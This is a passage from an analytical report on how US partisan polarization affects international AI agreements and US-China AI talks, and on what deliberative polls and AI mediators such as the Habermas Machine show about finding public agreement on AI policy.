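Polarization may also weaken existing commitments. *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?* (Webley-Brown and Sukin, 2025) reports an experiment in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Britain in which polarization and divided government lowered confidence in America's commitment to protect its allies with nuclear weapons. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, polarization reduced trust whichever party was in power. If so, electing a president who favors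 cooperation would only partly repair the damage.

Rivals seem to respond to polarization differently from allies. Myrick and Wang (*Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, 2024) ran an experiment in China and examined how rival governments behaved after the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They found no robust evidence that American polarization makes rivals more assertive. That is mildly reassuring about China, but a rival that doesn't exploit a country's divisions might still refuse to sign agreements with it.

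### New START, the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal

The United States joined each of these agreements under President Obama, by different routes.

| Agreement | American approval | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New START, limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons | Senate vote of 71 to 26, December 2010 | Biden and Putin extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
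| Paris Agreement on climate change | Obama alone, 2016 | The United States left under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021 and left under Trump again in January 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Obama alone, 2015 | Trump withdrew in May 2018 |

Obama needed Republican support to reach the 67 Senate votes required for New START. He promised more than $80 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex, and 13 Republicans then joined all 58 Democrats and independents in supporting the treaty. It remained in force through Trump's first term. It ended because Russia stopped cooperating during its war in Ukraine and because the treaty allowed only one extension.

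Obama never submitted the Iran deal as a treaty. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting it, two short of the 60 they needed. The deal went ahead with the support of 42 senators, 25 fewer than a treaty would have required. Myrick recounts that the Republican senator Tom Cotton had already warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could easily reverse the deal.

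In theory, opposition in Congress can help American negotiators demand more from another country. Myrick thinks polarization had gone too far for this to help Obama's negotiators with Iran, because Republicans preparing for the 2016 primaries had reason to contradict the White House openly or even derail the talks. The Senate's doubts can help a negotiator get a better deal only if the other side believes that some deal would satisfy the Senate.

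Once the other party took power, the United States left both agreements that Obama had joined without Senate approval, but it stayed in the one the Senate had approved. This suggests that Senate approval may help agreements last. But presidents tend to send the Senate only agreements that already have support in both parties, so approval may just be a sign that a treaty would have lasted anyway.

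Presidents can also submit international agreements to a vote in both houses of Congress instead of seeking a treaty or acting alone. A 1974 trade law, which Putnam discusses, guaranteed trade agreements a yes-or-no vote in Congress. Under later versions of this procedure, Congress approved Trump's trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. The House passed it 385 to 41 in December 2019, one day after impeaching him. Extreme hostility between the parties didn't stop them from approving a deal they both liked. But in 2025 Trump imposed new tariffs on both countries despite the agreement, so broad support in Congress didn't protect it even from the president who had negotiated it.

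Party division doesn't explain every failure to join an international agreement. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, which then included China. President Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol for approval. Senators from both parties could raise the same objection to an AI treaty that left out a rival.

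### AI summits and international bodies

Most international AI initiatives require much less of governments than these treaties did, and American participation in them has varied. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government, led by the center-left Labour Party, said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little to address national security.

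The change of president evidently affected the American position, since the Biden administration had signed a declaration on AI risks at the first summit in this series, in Britain in 2023. The British refusal shows that a government could object to the text for other reasons. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that emphasized access to AI and its economic benefits. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at the summit that the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI, but it is apparently willing to sign a statement that imposes no requirements on American companies.

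The United Nations General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first two dialogues scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American opposition has not stopped the panel, which can assess evidence but can't bind anyone. Party division probably explains some of the hostility, since a future Democratic president might support the panel, but members of both parties have long resisted giving UN bodies authority over American companies.

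The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy is the only binding treaty of the group. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it in September 2024. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States has not ratified it, most likely because the presidency changed. The treaty is also weak, because it lets each country choose how to apply the rules to private companies and exempts national security. Party division doesn't explain this weakness, since Biden's negotiators had pressed for lenient treatment of the private sector.

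Chatham House, a London think tank, blames the lack of enforceable AI agreements on obstacles that would remain even if Democrats and Republicans agreed. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate the industry at home, and that China can't accept inspections of confidential models and training processes. International institutions lack enforcement powers, and countries that depend on American or Chinese technology care more about access to it than about strict rules.

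Polarization enters Chatham House's account indirectly. Chatham House observes that people increasingly treat scientific expertise as partisan, which makes it harder for countries to agree on what the risks are. It also says that American withdrawals from climate accords and the World Health Organization have undermined international institutions. Those withdrawals followed changes of party in the White House.

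### Talks between the United States and China

AI safety talks between the US and China have survived a change of party in the White House. Biden's officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a gap, Trump and Xi agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former officials told Chow that such talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

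In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and competition as the main difficulties. Trump and Xi approved a channel for such incidents at their Washington summit later that month (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026), but the summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

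*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It also reports that Bessent expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

At a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's earlier agreement with Biden covered only nuclear weapons. The same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including through data centers abroad. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December.

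None of these commitments needs a Senate vote, so party division can't block them. Rivalry between the two countries better explains their modest scope. Trump and most of Congress want to stay ahead, and Myrick lists technological competition with rival powers among the areas where the parties still cooperate. Agreement between the parties may therefore hinder an ambitious deal with China, since neither wants to look willing to give up the American lead.

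Xi also has to negotiate at home, although he doesn't face an opposition party. Putnam stresses that ratification need not be democratic, citing the Japanese military's special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. Chinese generals or security officials might similarly resist a promise to let foreigners inspect their data centers.

The incident channel could easily outlast Trump, because it costs little and serves both governments. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is an encouraging precedent. The two governments set it up in 1963 without a treaty, and it survived every change of president through the Cold War and after. Limits on AI development would be harder to preserve. They would cost companies money every year, so a new president who wanted to leave the agreement would have their support.

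If Trump wanted a treaty, he might find it easier to ratify than a Democratic president would. Republicans may hold only 44 Senate seats from January 2027, so even with all of their votes he would need 23 Democrats. But many Democrats already want stricter AI rules, and Trump's approval would signal to Republicans that their party favored the treaty. A Democratic president with 56 seats would need only 11 Republicans, but they would have to support the other party's president on a concession to China.

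### What Americans think about acting with other countries

American voters are more divided by party over cooperating with other countries on AI than over protecting the public from it. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 15–18, 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). About 6 in 10 Democrats favored coordination and about 6 in 10 Republicans favored independence, a gap of roughly 20 points. The gap was only 6 points on whether regulation should put protecting the public ahead of innovation, which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favored.

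People asked about "other countries" may think of foreign regulators, and Pew had already found that Republicans trusted the European Union's regulators much less than Democrats did. Specific proposals can draw more bipartisan support. In the University of Maryland survey, about three quarters of each party favored a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons.

The wish to stay ahead of China also divides people. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, and found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Harris voters were more worried than Trump voters, by 70% to 60%, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Overall, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted to continue. Among Harris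 voters, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that people were split on whether to accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. An agreement that also bound China would remove much of this objection, so opposition to an American pause doesn't reliably predict opposition to a joint one.

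These opinions might also change with the president. If Myrick's crisis experiment applies to AI, many Republicans who want the country to act alone would probably accept a deal that Trump signed, and some Democrats who want coordination would find fault with it. Such support would help a president make a deal but might not last under the next one.

### Deals that governments can check

Verification reduces how much governments need to trust one another. Suppose a government gains 10 from a pause that the other side respects and loses 30 if the other side secretly continues. It should agree only if it thinks the chance of compliance is at least 75%. If inspections catch 80% of cheating early enough to limit the loss to 5, the expected loss from cheating falls to (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 30) = 10, and a 50% chance of compliance is enough. Inspections also make compliance more likely, because a government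 that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

Verification can also reduce the need for trust between political parties, since a senator can rely on inspectors' reports without believing the president's assurances. In 1988 a Democratic-controlled Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve Republican President Ronald Reagan's treaty eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty let each side inspect the other's missile sites. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

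AI models are harder to inspect than missiles because anyone with a copy of a model can send it over a network. The computers that train the most advanced models are easier to track because they use many specialized chips from a few manufacturers, in data centers whose electricity use is visible.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a system in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep records that inspectors could compare with the snapshots, and governments would track chip sales to stop anyone from secretly stockpiling chips.

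Such a system might partly answer the Chinese objection that Chatham House describes, if inspectors could confirm the size of a training run without taking away the model. But each side would have to trust the monitoring equipment. Better training methods would also let developers build stronger models within a fixed limit on computing, so governments would have to keep negotiating lower limits, and each negotiation would give domestic opponents another chance to object.

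Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but that he thinks this is unlikely. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he would otherwise have democracies regulate the pace of development while using chip export controls and better security at AI companies to slow China. Although this alternative doesn't depend on trusting China, it does depend on successive American governments keeping the same controls and on allies believing that they will. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which would bind American companies whether or not China stopped.

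The commitment Trump and Xi have made so far would be difficult to verify. An inspector could watch an officer approve every strike and still not know whether the same software could act without approval, or whether engineers would change it the next day. The commitment therefore rests on each side's belief that the other also fears losing control of its weapons.

Verification also cannot stop a government from leaving an agreement openly. Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. A long notice period offers some protection. Trump announced his first exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until November 2020, and Biden rejoined within four months. A year's notice in an AI treaty would give a departing country's voters time to object and its partners time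 to resume their own work, if inspections continued until the last day.

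## What deliberative polls show about divided publics and AI

An AI law or treaty needs support that holds up when people debate it, and a deliberative poll tests for this more directly than an ordinary poll does. The best-known American example brought the parties much closer over one weekend, but most of the effect had faded ten months later. Deliberative polls on AI have found plenty of agreement, but most of them asked about products rather than laws.

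### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the 1980s. Its goal, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), is to learn what a cross-section of the public would think with enough time and information to consider an issue properly. It has seven steps:

1. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public, usually several hundred people.
2. Participants answer a questionnaire before they see any materials.
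3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views checks it for balance.
4. Organizers assign them at random to small groups, where moderators who keep their own opinions private lead them through the arguments.
5. Each group agrees on questions, and experts who disagree with one another answer them in front of everyone.
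6. Participants answer the same questionnaire again, in confidence.
7. A control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

The control group is necessary because opinions also change with the news. If support for a proposal rises 12 points among participants and 5 points in the control group, the event probably accounts for about 7 of the 12 points.

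Discussion doesn't always moderate people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization" holds that people who already lean the same way become more extreme when they discuss an issue. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

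Discussion among like-minded people can harden their views, partly because they hear mostly arguments for their own side. Suppose ten people lean toward a pause in AI development, and each knows three arguments for it and one against, all different. After a discussion, everyone has heard 30 arguments for a pause and 10 against, which can turn a mild preference into a firm one. If five of the ten lean the other way, with three arguments against and one for, everyone hears 20 on each side. The other cause is that people adjust their views to fit in.

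*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) argues that a deliberative poll counters both causes of polarization. The briefing and the mixed groups balance the arguments, and social pressure is lower because nobody has to reveal a final opinion to the group. A citizens' assembly has less protection against social pressure because its members usually have to agree on joint recommendations.

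### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States gathered in Dallas for a long weekend event called America in One Room, and all but three completed it. The participants met in groups of about 13 and rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home.

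Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had chosen the strongest answers at opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party leaned toward their party's end. The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant relative to the control group on 20. Those 20 include one proposal that both parties ended up supporting, although the gap between them did not shrink significantly.

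| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Iran nuclear deal | 7.93 → 8.50 | 3.09 → 4.52 | 4.84 → 3.98 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
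| Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The gap between the parties often narrowed without each side moving toward the other. On refugees, Democrats became more opposed to cuts, but the gap shrank because Republican support for cuts fell from 65% to 34%. Both parties turned against the savings bond, Democrats more sharply. On average, participants moved left in four of the five areas and right on the economy, so a simple liberal bias in the briefing is unlikely to explain these shifts.

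Affective polarization also fell sharply. Democrats' average thermometer rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6, while the control group's ratings barely changed. The increase is more than six times what Piccardi and colleagues achieved by moving hostile posts far down people's feeds on X, and about half the size of the national fall in such ratings since 1978.

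People with the most extreme opinions warmed the most toward the other party. Republicans who gave the strongest possible answer on 16 or more of the 26 proposals raised their average rating of Democrats by 24 degrees. But there were only ten of them, and their average started at 5, so it could hardly have fallen.

It isn't clear which part of the weekend produced these changes. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that the discussion matters. But participants also spent three days in a hotel with the same small group, and answered the final questionnaire just before they left. Some of the warmth they reported may have come from liking the dozen people in their group, or from politeness to the organizers.

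The results may not carry over to AI, because majorities of both parties favor most AI proposals, which therefore don't meet the definition of extreme polarization. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 Dallas proposals that also fell short of that definition. A deliberative poll on AI rules would probably narrow party gaps less than the Dallas event did on immigration, since the gaps are smaller to begin with. It could still show whether support holds up once people have heard about the costs.

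If party leaders do turn AI into a partisan issue, how much deliberation helps will depend on what they argue about. *DeliberationBench* notes that deliberation reduces polarization more on complex policy questions than on symbolic ones tied to people's identities. It would therefore be easier to moderate a policy argument about who should test AI models than a symbolic one about whether AI belongs to greedy billionaires or to patriots competing with China.

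### How long the effects last

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event. They combined the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by July. On foreign policy it fell from 3.87 to 2.87, then rose to 3.71. The long-term effect on opinions seems to disappear when participants are compared with the control group. Participants' feelings about the other party also reverted.

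Fishkin and colleagues reply that deliberative polls are meant to show what informed people think, so a recommendation made right after the event is still useful even if participants later forget the arguments. This is a good answer when a legislature is choosing between versions of an AI bill, but a weaker one when a law has to stay in force through several elections.

A legislator's own voters won't have attended the deliberative poll. Among Republicans at the Dallas event, support for letting immigrants who came illegally as children stay in the country rose from 36% to 61%. A Republican senator who voted with that majority would still face primary voters whose support was much closer to 36%. This matters less for AI rules, because most voters in both parties already support them.

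The effect on voting seems to have lasted longer. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Part of this 24-point gap comes from who attended. The share of Republicans was 5 points lower among participants and the share of Democrats was 3 points higher, which could explain about 8 points of the gap. Participants were also better educated and started out slightly more liberal.

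More participants voted for Biden than expected, even after a statistical adjustment for party, demographics and earlier opinions. The difference was mainly among people with moderate policy views. Fishkin and colleagues attribute it to a "civic awakening", since participants were also more likely to follow the campaign and to think their opinions were worth hearing. They add that the effect could favor the other party in a different election. Even so, Republican politicians may be reluctant to pay for larger events if they expect participants to vote Democratic.

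### What companies have asked the public about AI

Meta has sponsored several deliberative polls with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one held in October 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. Participants met by video and considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat users.

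Participants' views moved in similar directions in all four countries. Support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 7 to 11 points. After deliberation, between 78% and 88% in each country accepted the practice if users knew about it and could delete their history. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country.

The countries moved in the same direction but did not end up much closer together. Brazilians were the most positive about AI and Americans the least, and the gap between them narrowed from 28 points to 27. On whether chatbots should draw on perspectives from the country that made them, the gap between the most and least supportive countries narrowed from 34 points to 30. This isn't surprising, since each country deliberated separately in its own language and participants didn't hear the reasons of people in other countries.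 The forum is therefore weak evidence on whether deliberation could help countries agree on AI rules.

Gaps between people who had used chatbots and people who had not generally narrowed. The results also cover differences by gender, age and education, but not by party, so they can't show whether American Democrats and Republicans moved closer together.

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 expressed interest. It invited 3,974, and 1,545 attended, or 9.4% of those interviewed. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education, and call the participants highly representative. Yet 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while the Pew Research Center found in February 2024 that only 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots were evidently more familiar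 with them than most. This may have distorted the results only slightly, because users and nonusers generally held similar views.

Sponsorship is a more serious problem. An advisory committee checked the briefing, but Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users. The questions covered whether chatbots should tell jokes that offend people, sound human or act as romantic partners. None of the main questions covered which laws should apply to the companies or who should enforce them. Participants also left more positive about AI, and the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71%. Learning about a technology can legitimately make people more positive about it, but a company that sells the technology benefits whatever the cause.

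Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. It had about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of about 1,000, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford CDDRL, which houses the lab. Participants wanted to choose whether an agent remembered their habits, and wanted agents to be open about the tasks they completed. They became less likely to call proactive agents intrusive. The countries again deliberated separately. In India, 1,068 people answered the first survey and 271 completed the one after deliberation, according to Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*.

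Six companies (Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash) joined a similar forum in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, and other outside organizations vetted the materials. Participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks but were more open to it if the user had to approve the final action. People in both countries preferred agents that adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from location or language.

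Involving several companies makes it harder for any one of them to shape the questions, but they all share an interest in selling agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents the findings as useful guidance on what people expect but does not commit the companies to follow them.

### Reading the arguments without a discussion

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses a cheaper method, an online survey in which respondents read a briefing, rate arguments for and against each proposal, and then choose. Experts from each side review the text. The briefing in Program for Public Consultation (2025) began with the benefits of AI, including new drugs, earlier detection of tumors and trillions of dollars in economic growth, before turning to the dangers.

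Opponents of regulation got a fair hearing. Arguments against government testing of AI, such as the warning that too much caution would hurt innovation, struck 59% to 69% of respondents as convincing. More respondents, 77% to 84%, found the arguments in favor convincing, and 79% ended up supporting the tests. This result is better evidence of firm support than answers to a one-line poll question.

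The published results are not evidence that the briefing changed anyone's mind, because they give opinions only after the arguments and there is no control group. Reading arguments is also easier than defending a view in front of people who disagree. The samples come from opt-in online panels, with response rates of 7% to 9%.

The program asked about the same proposals in surveys of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 and 2,509 adults in February 2026. The tests and audits would apply to AI that makes decisions with major effects on people, such as decisions on hiring or health insurance claims.

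| Proposal | Democrats 2025 | Republicans 2025 | Democrats 2026 | Republicans 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use | 81% | 84% | 82% | 78% |
| Government audits of programs in use | 78% | 82% | 77% | 73% |
| Labels on deepfakes shared publicly | 81% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| No deepfakes in campaign ads | 78% | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% | 82% | 81% |

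Republican support fell by 6 points for tests and 9 points for audits, which is probably more than sampling error, while Democratic support hardly changed. Support for the other three proposals rose in both parties. Tests and audits are the two proposals that give officials power over companies' software, and Republican and Democratic legislators also differ most on them. Trump's order against state AI laws came between the two surveys, so the drop could be an early effect of a party cue. Still, nearly three quarters of Republicans wanted audits.

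The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans supported a treaty on large-scale AI programs. When Fox News asked in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI, the parties differed by about 20 points. Party loyalty may affect answers less when a question describes what a treaty would do than when it asks about international coordination in general, although the two surveys also differed in other ways.

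The program then surveyed 19,564 people between late May and June 2026 in 11 states and 28 House districts with competitive elections. Majorities of both parties supported every AI proposal in every state and district. Support for a new federal AI agency ranged from 66% to 85% among Republicans and from 76% to 89% among Democrats. Audits had the lowest support in any one place, at 59% in each party. Legislators in these places have the most reason to worry about offending either side, but a vote for these rules would apparently offend few people.

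In October, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) counted 82 policies on 14 topics, including AI, that majorities of both parties supported in every competitive state and district. The program's director, Steven Kull, concluded that there is far more common ground among the people than in Congress. But the researchers chose questions that had already drawn support from both parties in earlier surveys, so the count can't show how often Americans agree in general. The selection matters less for AI, because the AI policies are real proposals, mostly from congressional bills, that Congress has not passed.

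### Deliberation about AI law, and what governments did with it

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on Colorado's 2024 law on AI systems that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Their discussions included the legal duties of the companies that build such software and of those that use it.

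The sample is small for comparing parties. If 80 of the 202 participants were Democrats and 80 were Republicans, a gap between them in a single survey would have to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. None of the party gaps in the Maryland surveys is that large. An event of this size is better suited to learning which details of a law trouble people once they understand it.

Colorado reached its own compromise through a policy working group, not a deliberative poll. Business groups and the Trump administration had criticized the state's 2024 AI law, and in 2026 the working group, whose members included the president of the state Chamber of Commerce, unanimously backed a replacement. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* attributes the agreement to the group's hard discussions. The members had a stake in the law and influence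 over legislators, neither of which a random sample can offer.

During Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, European officials also consulted a citizens' panel on AI. Its 60 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and gave policymakers their recommendations. The EU had already settled the text of the AI Act, so the panel could influence only what came after.

Taiwan offers the closest link between deliberation and a law. On March 23, 2024, its Ministry of Digital Affairs and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on using AI against false information. The ministry invited people by random text message, and 447 citizens took part online. One topic listed in the lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or take other approaches. Audrey Tang, then the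 digital minister, said in the ministry's *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* that participants broadly favored digital signatures and more oversight of the platforms, particularly for advertising.

Later that year, Taiwan passed a law that imposes large fines on platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content, such as fake videos of celebrities endorsing products, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. Opposition parties held a legislative majority, so the law needed votes from outside the president's party. The law's timing and content fit the poll's results but don't prove that the poll caused it, because online fraud was already a widespread complaint and the ministry had its own reasons to act.

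Even in Taiwan, discussion may not change many minds on some AI questions. At a workshop in December 2024 run by vTaiwan, a civic group that uses online tools to debate policy, only 30% of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) interprets this as a sign of entrenched positions. People have long disagreed about how far to trust markets, and one workshop was unlikely to settle that dispute. Taiwanese politicians didn't have to settle it to pass the fraud law, because they only had to agree that platforms should remove fake advertisements.

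## Whether AI mediators can find agreement across divides

AI mediators draft statements that people with opposing views might all accept, which could speed up the search for points of agreement like the one behind Taiwan's fraud law. Other software looks for agreement among opinions people have already expressed. Both approaches have found common ground on contested subjects, but researchers have rarely tried them on AI rules or on Americans divided by party.

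### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the best-known AI mediator, which they built at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Participants never talk to one another. The system works like a mediator who meets each side of a dispute in private and then proposes terms:

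1. About five people each spend five minutes writing a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these paragraphs to draft a batch of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
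6. Each person privately criticizes the winning statement. The system drafts and selects again with the criticisms included, and the participants rank the revised statements.

The voting rule is designed to pick the statement that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Suppose five people discuss who should test AI models before release. Statement A gives the job to the government, B gives it to independent laboratories and C leaves it to the companies. Two people rank the statements A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. Only one person puts B first, so B would come last if people voted only for their first choice. But three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins.

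This simulated election contributed more to people's approval than any other part of the system, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay on the project. The model that predicts rankings was trained on earlier participants' choices. Results were worse when the researchers instead prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model without this training.

### What the British experiments found

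The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a generous bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants still preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

A 12-point lead over briefly trained amateurs doesn't show that the system would beat professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The system's main advantage may be that it takes seconds to do what took people several minutes.

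The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index subtracts the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 and an evenly split one scores 0. The average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to a 65–35 split becoming 69–31, with about four people in a hundred changing sides. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

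Agreement did not change in 75 further groups whose participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. The mediator's statement therefore seems to matter, but it may not need to come from AI. Groups converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The statements represented minority views fairly well. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. But participants' own opinions more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

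The most realistic test was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population, who met for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions did not change on Brexit, where people had taken sides years earlier. If AI becomes a party issue in the United States, opinions about it could become hard to shift too.

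Two gaps make it hard to compare these results with those of deliberative polls. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after the discussions, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* criticizes the study for not measuring respect, trust or empathy between participants. The experiments are therefore evidence about disagreement on issues, not about affective polarization. People who never meet also have less opportunity to start liking one another than those who spent a weekend together at the deliberative poll in Dallas.

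### Tests and extensions since 2024

Later studies of related systems, mostly ones that join a live conversation, have had mixed results. In *PTFA* (2025), 16 groups of three held two discussions each. Participants agreed less with the group's conclusion when an AI facilitator took part, mainly because the model had trouble keeping to the planned phases of the discussion. The study is too small to support many conclusions about AI facilitators in general, but it shows that a badly timed one can hinder a discussion.

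*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) is more encouraging. Groups of three had to choose the best candidate for a position, and the researchers ran 46 discussions in each of three conditions: no AI, AI help for individuals, and AI facilitation of the whole group. Facilitating the whole group brought out the most information about the strongest candidate. In half of those groups, at least two of the three members ended up with all the facts that made that candidate exceptional. But this task has a correct answer, unlike a dispute over values.

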